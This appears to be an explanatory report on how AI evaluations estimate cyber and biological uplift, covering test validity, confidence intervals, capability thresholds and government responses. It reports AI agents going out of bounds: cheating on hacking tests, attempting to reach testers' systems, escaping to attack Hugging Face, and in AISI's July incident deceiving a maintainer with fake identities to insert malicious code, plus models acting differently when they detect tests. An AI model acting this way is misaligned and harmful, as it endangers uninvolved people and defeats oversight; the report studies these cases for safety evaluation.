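Attribution is uncertain too. Hugging Face initially suggested that its attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The attacker turned out to be a group of agents from a leading AI company's test. Anthropic says investigators can no longer infer much about an attacker from the sophistication of an attack, because AI lets individuals carry out attacks that once suggested a state was responsible.

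The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the same attack without AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift in its cases by looking at speed, scale and depth, but its judgements depend on what investigators think the attackers could have done without AI.

Bengio and colleagues therefore judged AI's contribution separately for different kinds of attack. They considered it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information, because AI is good at writing such messages and many attackers were using it to do so. One company's data showed an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, but they thought AI's role in that rise was limited and probably less important than other causes.

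The Hugging Face intrusion is a rare exception. No person had planned to attack the company, so without AI the attack would almost certainly not have happened.

### The public record for biology

The closest equivalent for biology is a set of five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. As far as Anthropic knows, it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. The cases involve working scientists whose research on viruses or toxins could be used for either medicine or weapons. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm.

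The help the researchers received varied widely. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards had restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the benefit limited and mostly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic based these judgements on conversations and had no comparison group of similar researchers working without AI. A grant application is also only an early step towards a finished experiment.

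Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, but in three of them its automated safeguards had let the work through largely or entirely unhindered because the requests looked like legitimate science. News coverage again overstated how much was blocked. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, reported in its headline that the company had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons.

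Such requests are difficult to judge because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, as Anthropic points out, while a capable user can present every request as medical research. Even scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

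Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard its cases as evidence that AI-assisted biological attacks are imminent. But it can no longer say, as it did of its 2025 models, that its models are well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

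None of these cases is a known attack, but the absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety because such attacks are rare with or without AI. If the chance of a biological attack were 5% a year, three years would pass without one 86% of the time. If AI doubled the chance to 10%, three years would still pass without one 73% of the time.

Outsiders could also be unaware that someone is preparing an attack. An AI company can see what a user types but not what happens in the laboratory afterwards, and a failed attempt may never become public. Even a successful release could be hard to recognise as deliberate if the disease already occurs naturally.

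## Why can a test overstate or understate the danger?

A test overstates the danger when it is easier than a real attack, and understates it when testers get less out of a model than an attacker would. Many tests have both problems. AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, probably overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. Nobody can tell which effect is larger, because the size of most of these errors hasn't been measured.

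### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

No security team was watching Zero Energy, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on its virtual machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The models also had to obtain only one administrator's credentials, whereas a criminal would still have to find something worth stealing and get it out.

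Other differences could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. It had no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in an old network. In a real company, a model would have more to search through, but it might also find neglected machines to exploit and employees to deceive.

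The missing safeguards make the score too high only as a guide to what an ordinary customer could do, as AISI acknowledges.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A score can also be too high because the model had already seen the answer, which was OpenAI's concern about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. On the replacement test, however, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which had no published solutions for it to memorise. The perfect score may have exaggerated Astra's ability, but much of that ability was real.

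An agent can also look for answers while it works. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that CAISI searched the logs of its own past tests and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs of hacking puzzles online. Others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about, and the automatic grader had counted this as a success.

In one of CAISI's internal hacking tests, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a false success of this kind, compared with 0.3% for the puzzles with online walkthroughs. If a model appears to succeed in 20% of its attempts, but 4.8 percentage points of that come from crashing the server, its true success rate is about 15%, and the test has overstated it by about a third.

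AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often try to cheat, meaning they go outside a task's scope or break its rules. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

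These figures count attempts, most of which may have failed. AISI staff read the transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result, and they know of no cheating that has inflated a published score. But this checking is slow, and asking the models instead is unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

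Discarding these runs can make the test understate the danger. A criminal has no reason to respect the scope of a test, so a model that reaches its goal by breaking into a neighbouring machine has shown a skill that a criminal could use. AISI is right not to count such a run as solving the task, but the run is not evidence that the model is harmless.

### Why scores can be too low

A success shows that a model can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. A failure is weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too small a budget.

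AISI acknowledges that computing limits, such as the token cap in its time-horizon tests, affect how capable models appear. Zorz reports that AISI also thought better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could improve results on Zero Energy.

These changes could hardly raise the completion rate of the two Astra models, since both succeeded in every run they finished, but they might still make the attack faster or cheaper. The changes matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time it attempted the attack alone under AISI's conditions. An experienced attacker might have helped it succeed.

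That attacker could watch the model work and step in when it stalled. In the university hacking contest, an agent solved two of the five puzzles it had failed after a person gave it occasional guidance. Suppose a model completes an attack on its own in 10% of attempts. If a person can get a third of the failed attempts moving again, and half of those then succeed, the completion rate rises to 25%. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

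The errors that matter most depend on the target. For a small company with nobody watching its network, the lack of defenders in the test hardly matters, and the score could well understate the danger.

### What ten attempts can show

Even a perfectly realistic test would leave uncertainty due to chance. Long simulated attacks take hours or days, so AISI often makes only about ten attempts with each model. The 95% Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. It gives a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

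For n attempts, with p as the share that succeeded and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

When every attempt fails, the interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²). For ten attempts, the upper end is 3.84/13.84, or 28%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
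| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, yet it could be useful to a criminal with many targets.

The last row is GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy. The Wilson interval avoids a mistake in the simplest textbook formula, which would give an interval of 100% to 100%, as if 12 successes proved that the model could never fail.

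Small samples also make it hard to compare models. On the simulated network Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two. The confidence intervals for their success rates are 11% to 60% and 6% to 51%, respectively. AISI reasonably described the two models as comparable, but on these figures alone, either could be more than twice as reliable as the other.

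More attempts make the estimated success rate more precise, but slowly. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts instead of 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval would narrow from 11–60% to 22–40%.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. It accounts only for chance variation in those attempts, not for a grading mistake, a leaked answer or a setup error that helps the model every time.

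Most importantly, the interval doesn't account for differences between the test and the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra's record suggests a true success rate of at least 76% on Zero Energy when nobody is watching and the model has the same head start. If a real security team would stop half of these attacks, the success rate against a company with that team would be at most 50%, well outside the interval. If AISI made 120 attempts and all of them succeeded, the lower end would rise to 97%, but AISI would still know no more about the success rate against the defended company.

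A score supports statistical predictions only about similar tasks under similar conditions, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains. Siddik (2026) likewise concludes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that hacking benchmarks do not estimate real-world risk. To relate test scores to real-world risk, researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as the Hugging Face intrusion or AISI's exercise on a copy of its cloud platform.

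Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at telling tests from real use. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

### The test that reached real people

Giving the model what an attacker would have can make a test more realistic. When AISI did this in July 2026, some of the agents used their internet access against people unconnected to the test.

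AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison between a new simulated network and an existing one. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

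The activity started on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't discover it until 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the team noticed only because its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But some agents went out of bounds even when the instructions were correct. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

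A week before the alert, AISI's post on cheating had already described a model that tried to get into AISI's testing systems from an outside service when it was given a task that was accidentally impossible. AISI later admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

The behaviour was much more common in Mythos 5 than in the other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models combined. If the runs had been independent, the Wilson interval for Mythos 5 would be 11% to 35%, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

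Outside researchers disagreed about what the incident meant. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that people had asked a system to hack and it had hacked. She thinks describing the agents as "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried. He said that similar behaviour had appeared in several developers' models, which suggests it is hard to train away.

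AISI's choices made the incident possible, as Mitchell argues, but later experiments make it harder to blame the test conditions alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

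### The pause and the restart

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. NCSC had supported the work, and AISI had made the three changes it had promised:

- It controls internet access more tightly, and staff must now justify allowing it instead of doing so by default.
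- It monitors tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an action that goes out of bounds.
- It has reassessed how it designs tests and the systems they run on. In August it had also promised extra checks that a model can solve each task in the intended way.

Later that month, AISI (2026) stated that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions and practising an emergency shutdown.

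These controls make testing safer, but they can change the scores. An agent without internet access cannot fetch a tool or read a manual that a real attacker would have, so its score may be too low. It also cannot look up a published solution, as some models did in CAISI's tests, which could inflate its score. The net effect probably differs from task to task.

Testers can restore some realism by giving agents a limited connection to approved software. This is safer than open access, but agents can still escape. Siddik notes that OpenAI's agents had only a restricted connection for obtaining software packages before they got out and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which models accessed real organisations' systems from an outside company's test environment. The instructions described the test as an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to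 the internet.

Testers would learn more from a test with live defenders, realistic internet access and a capable model without safeguards, but a containment failure in such a test could also do more damage. This conflict will get harder to manage as testers try to answer the remaining questions.

### Why biology relies on proxy tasks

In biology, testers have put safety first by using proxy tasks, such as AISI's written tests and Active Site's laboratory work with a virus that cannot replicate by itself. AISI could stop its hacking agents within an hour, but nobody could reliably stop a dangerous organism once it had started to spread.

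Because testers avoid the dangerous task, they cannot check whether success on the proxy task predicts success on it. In cybersecurity, AISI can build a more realistic network and see whether a model that completed the old one also completes the new one. Real intrusions provide another check. Researchers who study biological weapons have very few real cases to learn from and cannot ethically create more.

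Suppose 5% of novices complete a proxy task. If one in five of them could also do the dangerous version, 1% of all the novices could. If only one in a hundred of them could, the figure would be 0.05%, or one novice in 2,000. A larger trial could measure the 5% more precisely, but it would not show how many of those people could do the dangerous version. Measuring that directly would require the experiment that the proxy is meant to avoid.

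A proxy test run with the safeguards on can also overstate the help a malicious user could get, because the model may answer the harmless version of a question but refuse the dangerous one.

Researchers can still check part of the chain, as AISI and the ABC-Bench team did when they tested models' plans and code in a laboratory. Such checks show whether good answers lead to successful work with harmless materials. Researchers must rely on expert judgement and a few historical cases to assess the remaining step, from harmless work to a weapon.

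## How are test results turned into decisions?

Developers and governments often act on test results before anyone has shown that a model can cause real harm. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on a new model because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. In December, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told UK organisations to reassess their defences after AI models took over a simulated network. There is no agreed way to convert a test score into a level of danger, so both decisions depended heavily on judgement.

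### What the thresholds say

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government commits to extra precautions. METR found such thresholds in nine of 12 published company safety policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Companies usually describe them as something a model could do or help someone do in the real world, because that is what they want to prevent. But most of their evidence comes from puzzles, simulated networks and question sets, so someone has to judge whether good results on those tests show that a model has the ability the threshold describes.

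In July 2026 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared three companies' thresholds for cybersecurity:

| Company | Threshold | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a novel attack from start to finish |
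| Google DeepMind | One level | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | None | – |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, whether or not attackers could already do it. A model that automates attacks criminals already carry out cheaply might therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

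Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 but still tests for hacking ability. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although it had no cyber threshold that required this. Without such a threshold, outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to.

### How much uplift is enough?

Google DeepMind's threshold requires "sufficient uplift" but gives no figure. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, according to the best estimate. A company whose threshold requires "sufficient" or "material" uplift could say that this result meets or falls short of that threshold, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

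*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* criticises companies for setting thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and for relying on private tests that outsiders cannot check. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, its competitors face pressure to do the same.

A fixed numerical threshold would have problems too, because a gain of ten percentage points on an easy task may matter less than a gain of two points on the step that usually stops an attack. But a company could at least state in advance which users it has in mind, what they could do without the model, and what kind of result would trigger precautions.

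### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what precautions a model needs. A model reaches the threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise a novel attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

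On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and a few days of tests. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

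On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model's perfect score on ExploitBench was doubtful evidence, because Astra might have seen the answers in training. Expert-led tests gave more direct support, with Astra finding previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It used them to break out of the browser's protective layer and, separately, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the operating system.

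This evidence is much closer to the wording of the threshold than a puzzle score is, but OpenAI still had to generalise from a few targets to "many" critical systems. In Irregular's tests on current products, Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which is a reason for some caution. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be, so a stricter reader could conclude from the same evidence that Astra did not meet the first condition.

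AISI's test on its Zero Energy network, which Astra took over in every completed run, is more relevant to the second condition. Constantin reported that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra were at the Critical level. AISI's view is valuable because AISI does not sell the models, but its test is limited because nobody was defending the network.

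### Why OpenAI still released Astra

Reaching the threshold did not prevent the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was available on 3 September, two days after the designation. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI must then also judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

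The safeguards have to stop malicious users and also the model itself, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. OpenAI reported progress on both:

- On a set of attempts to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In simulated tasks that tempted the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time. Astra never did.

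Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automated filters, extra restrictions on high-risk accounts and monitoring that can stop a task. Those layers probably make misuse much harder, but the refusal rate does not measure how well the whole system works.

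### What "cannot rule out" means

A company can wait to take precautions until tests show that a model has reached a threshold, or it can take precautions until tests show that the model has not reached it. The second approach, known as "cannot rule out", shifts the burden of proof to the people who think the model is safe.

The choice between these approaches matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack. Under the first approach, the developer has no reason to act. Under the second, the developer may still have to act, because the 95% Wilson interval for the model's true success rate extends to 28%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 73 attempts without a success, which is expensive when each attempt takes many hours. Even then, the result would apply only to the test conditions.

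OpenAI's August decision put Astra under stricter controls 25 days before the company reached a firm conclusion. If it had waited, it would have continued developing a model with critical hacking abilities under weaker security. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require stricter protections, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with them.

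The approach also has drawbacks. A developer might say it "cannot rule out" a danger when it thinks the chance is 5% or when it thinks the chance is 60%, so outsiders learn little from the phrase about how strong the evidence is. As models improve, testers may also be unable to rule out the danger for almost any new model. If every model then gets the same precautions, the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which models need more.

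### Anthropic's biology decisions

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 concerns new kinds. In its September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic had made the same pair of judgements about the earlier Claude Opus 5, saying that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave that model the chemical and biological protections it had already built for Opus 5. Treating a model as if it had reached a threshold does not require proof that someone could use it to make a weapon. Testers could not safely obtain that proof, so a threshold that required it might never trigger precautions.

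CB-2 needs different evidence because it concerns well-resourced teams rather than novices. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, explains that the tests measure whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The review notes that the decision depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November, which left little time for slow studies with specialists.

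The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing the best specialists might meet the old definition and not the new one.

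A model can provide significant uplift and still be below the threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic called the decision much less clear than for earlier models.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new models, agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in ability in advance. When Anthropic released an earlier model, he thought the company had chosen the right safeguards, but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

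Results in cybersecurity partly support his doubt. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend had predicted, and AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. AISI could see those jumps once it ran the tests, but a similar jump in biology might be harder to notice, because the most informative tests are slow and none can include the dangerous task itself.

### Turning scores into estimates of harm

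Thresholds give a yes or no answer and do not say how much harm a model might add. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate that harm in dollars. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in four steps:

1. They estimated the yearly damage from each kind of attack without useful AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
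2. They ranked tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty.
3. They asked estimators how attacks would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
4. They ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from the estimators' ranges and combined them into a range of yearly losses.

The basic formula is:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

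In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by a quarter, the total would rise to about $49 million. Because the numbers are multiplied together, modest changes in several of them can change the risk a lot, and modest errors in estimating them can make the risk estimate wrong by a similar amount.

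The researchers' example of ransomware attacks on small companies shows how large those errors might be. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on these attacks, then revised their answers after a group discussion. Getting human estimates for all nine kinds of attack would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts and estimate the effect on the other eight. They also had the model estimate the ransomware case so that they could compare its estimates with the human experts'.

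The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these numbers, halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine cases. It appeared to reduce losses from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's output sometimes attributed this to AI tools misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down, but the researchers think part of the decrease came from how the model expressed uncertainty.

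For quantities, the method calculates an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the original estimate is most likely 10 attackers, with a range of 1 to 100. The average is 23.5. If the language model also gives 10 as the most likely number but a range of 5 to 20, the average falls to about 11. The estimated risk would fall by more than half even though the most likely number had not changed.

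Researchers also use judgement when they decide which test scores are relevant. The largest estimated effect of 2025 models was on phishing, but neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people. The researchers also assumed that attackers could get past safeguards, and did not model how defenders might respond. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their estimates are more useful for showing where experts disagree, which simply labelling a model "high risk" does not do.

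### Why biology has no comparable figure

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a similar method to work out what a common threshold might be. For cyberattacks, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then estimates how much harm a model would add, adjusting for how the developer releases it. Restricted access lowers the estimate, and publishing the weights can raise it. The researchers chose illustrative values for these adjustments.

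For biology, the researchers concluded that they had too little evidence to support a numerical estimate, so they could use the method only to identify what evidence was missing. Researchers studying biological weapons have very few past attacks from which to estimate a starting level of harm, while cybersecurity researchers have many, even if the records are incomplete.

### How security agencies have responded

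Security agencies can act on test results without deciding whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (NCSC NZ, April 2026) advised organisations in New Zealand to prepare, because models had already shown they could find software flaws. The US government has a classified benchmark and its own threshold, but has published neither.

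The UK's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its advice. Organisations should:

- disconnect anything from the internet that does not need to be there, and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)";
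- replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor;
- strengthen logins, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

NCSC said the test results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that did not meet recognised security standards. It thought defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. It expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, which gives organisations a rough deadline.

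NCSC acknowledged that none of the advice was new, and organisations would benefit from following it even if the Zero Energy test was unrealistic and overstated what AI can do. The results mainly made the advice more urgent. NCSC said that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was now probably out of date.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Whether to act on a test result depends partly on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage if the danger is real. On average, it is worth taking if there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real. A test result can therefore justify a cheap precaution even if it falls far short of proving that a model could carry out an attack.

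Precautions that take useful tools away from defenders need stronger evidence. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The UK government's code pilot used AI to find critical weaknesses, and safeguards that blocked such work would leave more flaws for attackers to find.

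Waiting for operational proof avoids some of these problems, but the proof may come late. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents on 3 November, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to different kinds of activity, but they suggest that even a national agency may need weeks or months to recognise a change.

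The attacks also differed from what Zero Energy had tested. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, and were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. An agency that looked only at tests of the strongest models might have missed this, because the attackers did not need them.

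Figures for total damage would take even longer to show AI's effect. If AI added $5 billion a year to the estimated $500 billion cost of cybercrime, the total would rise by 1%. That increase would be far too small to detect because the estimate could be wrong by hundreds of billions.

In biology, the clearest proof of operational use would be an attack, so developers have good reason to act on weaker evidence, provided they revisit the decision as better evidence arrives. Excess caution is easier to correct, because a developer can later relax a filter that is too strict but cannot recall an open-weight model that proves more dangerous than the tests suggested.
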